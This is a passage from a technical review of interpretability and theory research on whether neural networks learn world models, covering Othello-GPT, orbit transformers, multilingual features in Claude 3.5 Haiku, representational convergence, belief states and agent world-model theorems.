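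The comparison program also had an advantage. A planet's orbit around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, so a network given only positions can't infer that mass. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its force predictions were still nonsensical. For our solar system, they scaled the forces so that each planet's mass made no difference, and the network failed there too.

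### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) blames three choices in the experiment's design. One is representing positions as tokens, using 7,000 narrow bins. Each bin's vector starts out random and unrelated to the others, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit plotted from the probe's output appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

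Fewer bins helped. In experiments with simple waves, the quality of the map followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^1.33

where D is the amount of training data and V is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. With too few bins, however, the network can't predict positions precisely.

Using the coordinates themselves as inputs removes the need to learn a map, but when the network then generates an orbit step by step, each small error feeds into the next prediction, and the planet soon falls into the sun or flies off. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from small errors. Its orbits were then more accurate than those of the best networks that used bins.

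Even so, forces did not emerge clearly until the researchers shortened the network's view of the past. Newton's laws allow this because two successive positions are enough to predict the next one. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position as a vector, and a is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. When the network could see only two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When it could see 100, the figure was about 0.9, but probes could recover the shape and orientation of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The network with the longer view apparently fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done.

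These results show that an ordinary transformer can represent the forces behind an orbit. They also show that a network without Newton's law may still have a coherent model, because an ellipse describes the entire orbit. But Liu and colleagues concede that a transformer with a long context does not learn Newton's law even when its coordinates are good. The short-context network learned it only after people who already knew the physics had chosen how much of the past it could use, and it predicted distant positions less accurately than the long-context network.

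The force result is less impressive than an R² of 0.999 suggests. Rearranging the equation gives

a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²

so the force is nearly a linear function of the two positions that the network receives and the one it has to predict. Any network that does this task well will probably contain the force in a form that a linear probe can read. In the terms of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, such a representation is hardly emergent. Liu and colleagues also rely on probes alone, which can't show whether the network uses the force or would apply it to a new task.

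The role of the bins is also uncertain. The 0.86 figure applies only to the vectors at the network's input. The original network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have had more precise information about location than the probe found in the input vectors.

### Local rules in Othello-GPT

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a 2024 analysis in which a group of student researchers examined individual units in Othello-GPT to see how it works out the board. They found that many units followed narrow rules. One unit's rule was roughly to mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved at A4. Another's was to treat B4 as empty if it doesn't appear before A4 in the list of moves.

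Some of these rules are wrong in some positions, and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right board. The students conjectured that the network adds up the results of many such rules instead of following one short procedure, though they could not rule out that it also contains a short procedure. Their work had apparently not been peer reviewed when Mitchell wrote about it.

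Mitchell was unimpressed by the original nonlinear probes, but the linear probes and edits of Nanda and colleagues changed her mind, especially after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the results. She accepts that Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board causally affects its output. But she expects a world model to be abstract and easy to use, and she compares a large collection of local rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles. She concludes that there is no strong evidence yet for abstract world models in large language models.

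She suspects that people form abstract models partly because they can't memorise huge numbers of rules, and that machines may need similar limits. The orbit experiments a year later gave this idea some support, since limiting a network to two past positions changed what it represented.

### Whether local rules can make up a model

The rules of Othello are local, because each capture depends only on the squares in one straight line. There are 960 combinations of a playable square, a direction and a number of trapped discs, so a programmer could write a separate capture rule for each. The program would be tedious to read and would not work on a larger board, but it would update every position correctly, and any two move sequences that led to the same board would lead to the same predictions. A network can therefore have a coherent model that consists of hundreds of local rules.

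Othello-GPT may be a less clear example of this. The version trained on random games passed the compression test 98% of the time, so whatever rules it uses are almost always consistent about which moves are possible. The students described how the network computes its board, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether its predictions are consistent, so their findings can both be right.

Rules that don't use the state are a bigger problem. Suppose a network that gives taxi directions has learned that "east" usually follows two turns south on trips to a certain address. This rule can give the right answer on thousands of ordinary trips without any record of where the taxi is, then fail after the first detour. Othello-GPT may also have some such rules, since late in a game it often finds the correct moves before it has worked out the correct board.

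Even a set of rules that updates the state can be incomplete. If the programmer forgot 20 of the 960 capture rules, the program would still predict legal moves most of the time, but it would make the same mistakes whenever those captures came up. If the missing captures were rare, its average score on ordinary games would barely drop, so tests with detours, unfamiliar openings and hostile opponents are more informative.

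## Abstraction across rules, languages and networks

The Othello program with 960 separate capture rules would be useless if somebody renamed the squares. A more abstract program would need only a list of the new names. In a neural network, a representation is abstract if it stays the same when the surface form changes. There are at least three versions of this idea:

- Across symbols: the same question in English and French produces the same representation.
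- Across tasks: a network that plays two games on one board represents the board in the same way for both.
- Across networks: systems that trained separately arrange their inputs in the same way.

A network can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Four games on one board

The experiments in *MetaOthello* cover the first two versions. They use small transformers like Othello-GPT, which learned ordinary Othello ("Classic") and three variants:

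| Game | Difference from Classic |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour |
| DelFlank | The starting discs are spread out, players may move next to any disc of their own colour, and trapped discs leave the board |
| Iago | The rules are the same, but each square has a different token |

Some networks trained on only one game, while others trained on 40 million lists of moves, half from each of two games, with no label showing which game a list came from. Every network scored above 0.98 on a scale where 0 means guessing evenly among all moves and 1 means giving every move the right probability.

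The researchers then fitted separate board probes for the two games in each mixed network. The probe directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in most layers for Classic and NoMidFlip, but only about 0.67 for Classic and DelFlank. Yet using the Classic probe's vectors to change a disc in a DelFlank game changed the predicted moves almost as accurately as using DelFlank's own vectors. This is better evidence than the similarity scores because it shows that later layers respond to the same set of directions under both sets of rules.

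### A board turned in latent space

For Iago, the researchers had to apply a rotation before comparing the probes. Suppose two arrows run from the origin to the points (2, 0) and (0, 1). A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the points to (0, 2) and (−1, 0). The distance between the points and the angle between the arrows stay the same, but each arrow is now at right angles to its old direction, so the cosine similarity between its old and new positions is zero. Similarly, rotating a latent space with hundreds of dimensions can change every number in every vector while preserving the distances and angles between them.

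The Classic and Iago directions had a raw similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance. The researchers then calculated, for each layer, the rotation (with reflections allowed) that best aligned the two sets. This raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. Random directions score this high because a probe has only 192 directions, three for each square, in a 512-dimensional space, which leaves a lot of freedom to align them.

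A second test is more convincing because it used new games. The researchers calculated one rotation for the whole network from the activations on matching Classic and Iago games. They then ran other Classic games through the network, rotated the activations at a single layer, and checked whether the output was right for Iago. The output was nearly perfect for every layer except the last. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9, far worse than guessing.

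The network learned the same structure under both notations. *MetaOthello* concludes that this structure is abstract, but the network may hold two copies of it. Directions at right angles to each other don't interfere, so the network could keep a Classic board and an Iago board in separate parts of its latent space. A rotated board is also a different input to the later layers, because their weights are fixed. *MetaOthello* cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues in which Othello networks aligned different vocabularies only if the vocabularies shared some tokens. Networks therefore don't seem to form a single board shared between notations automatically.

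### Moves that are legal in two games

Many lists of moves are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. If a move traps three discs in a row, Classic flips all three, while NoMidFlip leaves the middle one alone. The best prediction for a next move x after the moves s is

P(x | s) = P(Classic | s) × P(x | s, Classic) + P(NoMidFlip | s) × P(x | s, NoMidFlip)

For example, suppose the two games are equally likely so far, with 10 legal moves in Classic and 8 in NoMidFlip. A move legal in both should get a probability of 0.5/10 + 0.5/8, or about 0.11. A move legal only in Classic should get 0.05.

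The network uses mostly the same board representation for both games, with a small mechanism that separates them. The MLP in layer 4 writes a signal about the squares whose contents differ between the two games, and almost none about the others. One attention head in layer 5 passes the signal on, and that layer's MLP processes it further.

The researchers tested the mechanism by pushing all three parts towards one game or the other. They measured Classic's share of the probability on moves that were legal in only one of the games. This share started at 0.48, rose to 0.68 when they pushed towards Classic, and fell to 0.01 when they pushed towards NoMidFlip. The same kind of edit to the next most influential head in layer 5 had no effect. Disabling the mechanism increased the probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. An ordinary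 accuracy test could easily miss this increase, because the total probability of legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964.

Results differed for the network trained on Classic and DelFlank. DelFlank allows many more sequences than Classic, and out of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in Classic at move 10. On sequences that are legal in both games, probes at layer 5 read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%. The network apparently treats these sequences as Classic from early on, and steering it towards DelFlank worked in layers 2 and 3 but not in layer 5. Whether a network keeps two interpretations available therefore depends on how often both were useful in training. All of these networks shared the same small architecture and were trained on equal amounts of two games, so the results don't show what happens when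 a model learns thousands of overlapping rule systems in unequal amounts.

### The same question in three languages

The Iago problem arises in a messier form in language models, since translations share a meaning but often no tokens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. To trace the computation, they replaced the model's MLPs with an approximate substitute containing 30 million features, many of which people can label.

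Researchers found features for smallness, for opposites and for the language of the answer. Of the 27 features in the groups they called multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three of their simplified diagrams, so fewer features drove the answers in all three languages than were active in all three.

The researchers edited the original model by replacing its features for opposites, in each language, with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the right language. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" also worked across languages, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym edit used six times the features' normal strength, which may push the model outside its usual range, but it started to work at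 about four times in all three languages.

For a broader test, the researchers recorded which features were active in paragraphs on many topics and in Claude's translations of them. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. For example, if an English paragraph activates 30 features and its French translation activates 40, with 14 in common, the overlap is 14/56, or 0.25. As a control, they calculated the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. The features were highly language-specific in the first and last layers and much less so in the middle layers.

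Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese. Because these pairs use different scripts, the result helps to rule out similar spelling as the explanation. But two models are not enough to establish a trend, and some of the overlap could still come from matching text, since numbers and some names look the same in any translation.

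Many of the shared features still had stronger connections to English words than to their equivalents in other languages, so Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output. An obvious possible explanation is that the training data contained too much English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested the role of the data by retraining models on different mixtures of languages, and found shared representations even when no language dominated.

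All of this evidence depends on an imperfect substitute for the model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are cases where it worked. The edits show that some concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku are shared between languages, but they don't show what proportion are.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

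If one network can represent the same thing in the same way for English and Chinese, perhaps separate networks can do so for text and pictures. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claim that networks with different data and training objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Their argument has four steps:

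1. Pictures, sentences and other data are observations of the same underlying events.
2. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. In the best solution, the dot product of their vectors equals log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], plus a constant. Here P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together.
3. If each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching descriptions. A vision network and a language network will then learn the same similarities.
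4. Real networks approach this solution as they grow. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger networks can reach better solutions, and training favours simple ones.

The quantity in step 2 measures association. If two events each occur in 10% of moments and occur together in 5%, the ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5, and its logarithm is about 1.6. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 1% of moments, so the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0.

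Huh and colleagues acknowledge that step 3 is false for real data. For example, no photograph contains the same information as the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that representations will align only as far as the inputs share information. In a preliminary test, the representations of more detailed captions aligned better with those of the pictures.

Even if every step of the argument were true, two networks could converge on the same associations without having a world model in the dynamics sense. The association between a and b is symmetric, so it doesn't specify which came first, let alone how an action would change the world. Word embeddings capture similar statistics, and in Barenholtz's experiments these were enough for a rough map. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align. Its more basic objection is that a statistical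 model of reality isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it.

### How similar two networks are

Networks have different numbers of units, so researchers can't compare their vectors directly. Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. They took pictures and captions from Wikipedia and found the nearest neighbours of each picture in a vision model and of its caption in a language model. For each pair, they calculated the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, which is 0.3 if 3 out of 10 match. The score is the average of these shares.

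Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, and those that aligned more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another.

The highest score between language and vision models was about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, the score expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The best models shared about 16 times as many neighbours as expected by chance, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differed. This is convincing evidence that the models share some structure, but their representations are still far from the same.

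Other measures compare all the distances or similarities at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that many of these scores rise with a network's size even if the representations are unrelated. One cause is width, because two sets of random vectors look somewhat alike by chance when there are many dimensions and few inputs. The other is depth, because researchers usually report the most similar pair of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best chance match tends to be higher.

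To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole comparison many times, and found a threshold, τ, that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and any negative result counts as zero. If s is 0.50 and τ is 0.40, the corrected score is only 0.17.

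They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Further tests indicated that the networks match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and say that it refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it. That seems generous to the Platonic hypothesis, since a shared model of reality should presumably include more than lists of neighbours.

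The dispute has continued through 2026. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) states that the link between performance and similarity holds only for nearest neighbours, although Gröger and colleagues also found it in uncorrected CKA scores. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes four studies that used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that spurious correlations may explain some of the apparent alignment, and that a stronger hypothesis would have to cover how networks use their representations in tasks. In support of convergence, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some among networks that predict an environment, though their architecture limits it.

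### Two networks that draw the same skull

The Platonic argument rests on the assumption that better performance brings better representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges this assumption with networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces one image, which shows everything the network can do. Each hidden unit's activations also form an image, so a person can see what every unit contributes.

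One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, while an evolutionary algorithm changed the weights of the networks that generated the images and gradually added units. Nobody set a target, but one lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers without changing its output. They then gave a copy random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two images looked the same.

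The hidden units of the two networks differed. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units showed irregular patches, and the two sides became symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the picture. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a similar contrast between two networks that draw a Picbreeder butterfly.

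Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because separate parts of it do the same job, and entangled, because things that should vary independently affect one another. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce such representations in large models too, which would make it harder for those models to generalise, create and learn.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network had order that was spread across combinations of units. They examined these combinations, and changed the weights in random directions rather than one at a time. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the Picbreeder network still varied in meaningful ways.

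The comparison may also have been unfair to gradient descent. The trained network had to reproduce one fixed picture, and nothing in its training rewarded using the same weights for both eyes. People had chosen the Picbreeder skull's ancestors, and these were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls. Large models learn from enormous numbers of examples, which may favour reuse. Kumar and colleagues suggested training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether the representation becomes unified, but had not done so. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extends the comparison to how networks lose old knowledge as they learn new things, but again takes its well-organised networks from Picbreeder.

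For large models, Kumar and colleagues' evidence is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed all three when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. An image generator from 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. These failures fit the hypothesis, but they could also mean that a model has a single method that works badly on unusual inputs. Kumar and colleagues also point out that a model can stop making such errors and remain fractured inside, as the perfect skull shows. That is a fair point, but it means that behaviour alone can hardly count against the hypothesis.

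Kumar and colleagues' internal evidence includes the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, which they cite as a collection of heuristics in place of one proper algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model estimates the rough size of the sum in one set of steps and works out the last digit in another. But the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in astronomical tables and journal citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Although the method isn't the one taught in schools, this part of it is not fractured, because the model uses the same feature in very different settings.

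## Whether good prediction or action requires a world model

Several theorems come close to showing that a network can perform well only if it has a world model. If that were true, a good test score would be enough to show that a network had one, without a search of its activations. But each theorem rests on premises that real networks only partly satisfy, and the definition of "world model" varies among them.

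### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. Their theorem is narrower than the title suggests. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates it, only the simplest of the best possible regulators must be a coarser copy of the system, in which several system states may share one regulator state.

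The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the system's full state and always responds to it in the same way. Li and colleagues, whose own definition of a world model was inspired by the theorem, consider its premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the more basic objection that the theorem shows only that the regulator has a fixed action for each state. That action could be the same for every state, in which case the regulator would hardly be a model of the system.

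*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a replacement that needs far weaker assumptions. If an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within some set of good conditions, an observer can always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that the agent updates as it receives input. However, the observer supplies part of this interpretation, and the model may be trivial. For example, if the good range is 19 to 25 °C and a room never leaves it, a broken thermostat there counts as a good regulator whose only "belief" is that the room is within that range.

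### What an ideal predictor has to track

The argument from prediction is stronger. Suppose a machine is always in one of two hidden states, A or B. At each step it prints a symbol, "a" or "b", which matches its state 80% of the time. It then has a 90% chance of staying in the same state and a 10% chance of switching to the other. An observer knows these rules but sees only the symbols, and at first gives each state a probability of 50%.

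1. The machine prints "a". By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is in state A rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.
2. The machine may now switch, so the probability of A falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
3. The best prediction for the next symbol gives "a" a probability of 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

The pair (0.74, 0.26) is the observer's belief state. It depends on the order of the symbols as well as how many of each the observer has seen. The probability of A is 0.42 after the observer sees "a" then "b", but 0.58 after "b" then "a".

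Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the general rule:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states. Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the machine prints the symbol x and moves from one given state to another. The denominator, where **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

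To predict as well as possible at every step, a predictor has to distinguish any two pasts that imply different futures, even if both give the same odds for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues show this with a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives the next digit even odds of being 0 or 1. After seeing "01", the observer still gives even odds, but now knows that the next digit is random and that a 0 will follow it. A predictor that treated these two situations alike would do worse one step later.

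This argument has several limits. It applies most clearly to recurrent networks, which carry only their internal state forward and so lose any information that state leaves out. A transformer can attend to every earlier token and could recompute the belief at each step, so Shai and colleagues treat the claim about transformers as a hypothesis. Another limit is that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can produce the same sequence of symbols, so even a perfect predictor need not represent the one that produced it. Finally, the argument concerns what information a predictor must have, and that information could be in a form that no simple probe can read.

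### Belief states in small transformers

To test the hypothesis, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on symbols from artificial machines. One machine, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about which state the machine is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The theory predicts that these points will form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the probabilities of the three states, and the resulting points formed the predicted fractal.

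The map also worked on the 80% of inputs that the researchers left out of the fitting. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure had not created the fractal. The fractal also became clearer during training.

Mess3 is still a weak test of whether prediction creates a hidden model, because its belief states closely follow its next-symbol predictions. The machine with states A and B has the same weakness. If p is the probability of A, the network should predict "a" with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, so we can calculate p from the prediction. A belief state like this is not emergent in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because a simple function can recover it from the output.

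A second process avoids this problem. It prints two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. An observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had kept information about later digits that it did not need to predict the next one.

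However, the linear map worked only when the researchers concatenated the activations of all the layers. Training produced this linear representation, but good prediction does not require it. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts this process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly.

The processes that Shai and colleagues studied had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For a board game or ordinary language, a full belief state would need more numbers than the residual stream has, so a transformer would have to compress it, and nobody knows what it would leave out. Shai and colleagues also only read the belief states and did not test whether the transformers use them to compute the next ones.

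### Walks on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines how far a task's statistics determine the form of a network's representation. A walker on a grid takes 20 steps left, right, up or down, and must finish at a fixed point. Networks receive up to eight moves and predict the next one. The walker's position and the number of steps so far are enough to predict the rest of the walk, but predicting only the next move requires less information. In one version, obstacles give three positions the same odds for the next move, though only one of them is the finishing point.

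Transformers learned to predict these walks as well as possible. If the walker is at (x, y) after t steps, the activations just after the first attention step were close to a linear function of x/t, y/t and log t. Predicting the activations from these three quantities gave an R² of 0.86 to 0.99. An ordinary probe works in the reverse direction and would have shown only that the quantities were present somewhere in the activations. The three positions with the same next-move odds remained distinct.

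Attention gives all the moves so far about equal weight, and opposite moves contribute opposite vectors. After the moves right, right, up and left, the average is a quarter of a step right and a quarter of a step up, which is the walker's position divided by four.

The researchers used linear CKA, a similarity measure on which identical arrangements score 1, to compare transformers trained on different versions of the task. The well-trained ones scored 0.95 to 0.97 just after attention. Later layers adapted this shared map to each version, and similarity dropped sharply, in one comparison from 0.82 to 0.43.

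The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted equally well. Probes could read the same coordinates from these networks, but the coordinates accounted for only part of the networks' activations and were mixed with other information. Whether a network laid out a clean map therefore depended on its architecture, even though the task determined which predictions were best.

The map is easy to produce. The walker's horizontal position is the number of moves right minus the number of moves left, so a linear function can calculate it from the list of moves. The same is true of the crosses in tic-tac-toe. Under the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, such a map is barely learned. The ease of the calculation may explain why the transformers represented the position even where the next move did not depend on it. In Othello, averaging the moves would not give the board.

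### Many tasks and a preference for simple functions

Neither study explains why a network would represent the variables that people have in mind. Suppose two facts about a room are hidden, whether the door is open (z₁) and whether the light is on (z₂), and each has the value 1 or −1. A network could store z₁ and z₂, but it could also store z₁ and the product z₁z₂, which is 1 if the two values are the same. The second coding loses no information, because multiplying the product by z₁ gives z₂, so both codings allow perfect predictions.

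Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove that a preference for simple functions can determine the choice of coding. They write every function of such variables as a sum of products and define its degree as the largest number of variables in any one product. "Is the light on?" has degree 1 in the z coding and degree 2 in the w coding. The degrees are reversed for "Do the two facts match?", so each coding makes some tasks simpler and others more complex.

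If a network has only one task, building a general representation first is never simpler than solving the task directly. With many tasks, one representation can serve them all, which can make the overall solution simpler. But if all possible tasks are equally likely, every encoding that keeps the information requires equally complex solutions on average. The true hidden variables have an advantage only if tasks that are simple functions of them come up more often. Zhang and colleagues prove that even a slight bias toward such tasks is enough. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest solution represents the hidden variables exactly, except that it may reorder them or swap 1 and −1.

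The theorem has these main assumptions:

- The input fully determines the hidden variables, so there is no uncertainty of the kind that belief states describe.
- Every combination of hidden values occurs.
- The representation has exactly as many two-valued variables as the world does.
- Training finds the solution with the lowest total degree that performs every task perfectly.
- Some tasks ask for a hidden variable directly.

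The last assumption weakens the result, since a network that has to output a variable must obviously represent it. Zhang and colleagues reply that tasks requiring this are extremely rare when there are many variables, and they conjecture that the theorem often holds without such tasks.

A function that is simple for the task may be complicated for the network. Zhang and colleagues prove that when this happens, the representation that is simplest for the network can mix the hidden variables. In a small experiment, networks whose units compute max(0, z) fitted quadratic and cubic curves within the training range but were inaccurate outside it. Replacing max(0, z) with z or z² in half of the units greatly improved the results. The same change helped a transformer predict the motion of objects with new speeds and sizes.

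Zhang and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word amounts to doing many tasks at once. This is plausible, but the theorem can't show that those tasks favour the variables a doctor or an engineer cares about. The transformer that predicted orbits without a consistent law of force doesn't contradict the theorem, because that network was trained on only one kind of task.

### Agents with long goals

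Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, reject Brooks's view that a robot can do without a world model, at least for agents that can reach many different goals. Their theorem has three premises:

- The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its rules never change. The agent has at least two actions and can see the state.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences.
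- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. The theorem says that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition that happens 90% of the time, the bound gives these largest possible errors:

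| Longest goal, n | Agent with δ = 0.1 | Agent with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 101 | 0.045 | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 0.014 | 0.042 |

Even an agent that does far worse than the best possible agent must therefore have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself.

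In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets over a door sill in 70% of attempts, and its goal allows two options. It can turn left first and then get over the sill at most r times in ten attempts, or turn right first and then get over it more than r times. When r is 6, the first option has a 35% chance of success, so a good agent turns right. When r is 7, the chance is 62%, so it turns left. The switch at 7 shows that the robot's choices reflect a probability of about 7/10. For n attempts, the proof needs only n such goals, one for each threshold, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal.

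The theorem doesn't apply to agents that have only one-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract any information about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal for such goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

### Extracted from choices or present in activations

The theorem uses "world model" in the dynamics sense, and it concerns what an outsider can work out from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues argue that the model must also be in the activations, since the activations determine the choices. But a probe might not find it there, because the extraction procedure combines the agent's responses to many goals, each from a separate run, and no single run has to contain the transition probabilities. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history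 would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would.

Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses the model, for example to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that a related theorem about causal models doesn't show how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) similarly says that a controller that predicts future observations along with its actions can have exactly the same ability to control a system as one that only copies a demonstrator's actions.

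Richens and colleagues see some advantages in ignoring activations. Their procedure works on a system whose weights are secret, and it needs no training, whereas a trained probe may itself contain the model it appears to find in the agent. They add that testing for a model by intervention risks circular reasoning, because it assumes that the agent will adapt to the change, and adapting already requires a causal model. This objection seems unfair to the Othello experiments, in which researchers measured whether the network adapted to an edited board instead of assuming it would.

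The procedure also requires the outsider to know the agent's goal, because otherwise the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and model, as *Math for AI safety* points out. And the goals in the proof are unusual. A robot that can choose correctly between "at most seven successes" and "more than seven" must know the odds, since the goal tests for this almost directly. Cleaning kitchens well doesn't obviously require such knowledge. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would suffice, but leave finding them to future work.

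*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) instead examines what an agent's memory must retain from its history. An answer would be closer to what a probe measures.

### Agents that are neither ideal nor general

Real agents are good at some tasks and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that one transition the agent handles badly can invalidate a guarantee covering all goals, even if that transition hardly matters for most goals. It proposes instead to certify an agent only for specific tasks.

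To test what happens when their premise fails, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals however much training they had, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers could still extract the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This is encouraging, but 20 states are very few, and even when the average error is low, the error for a transition that causes an accident could be large.

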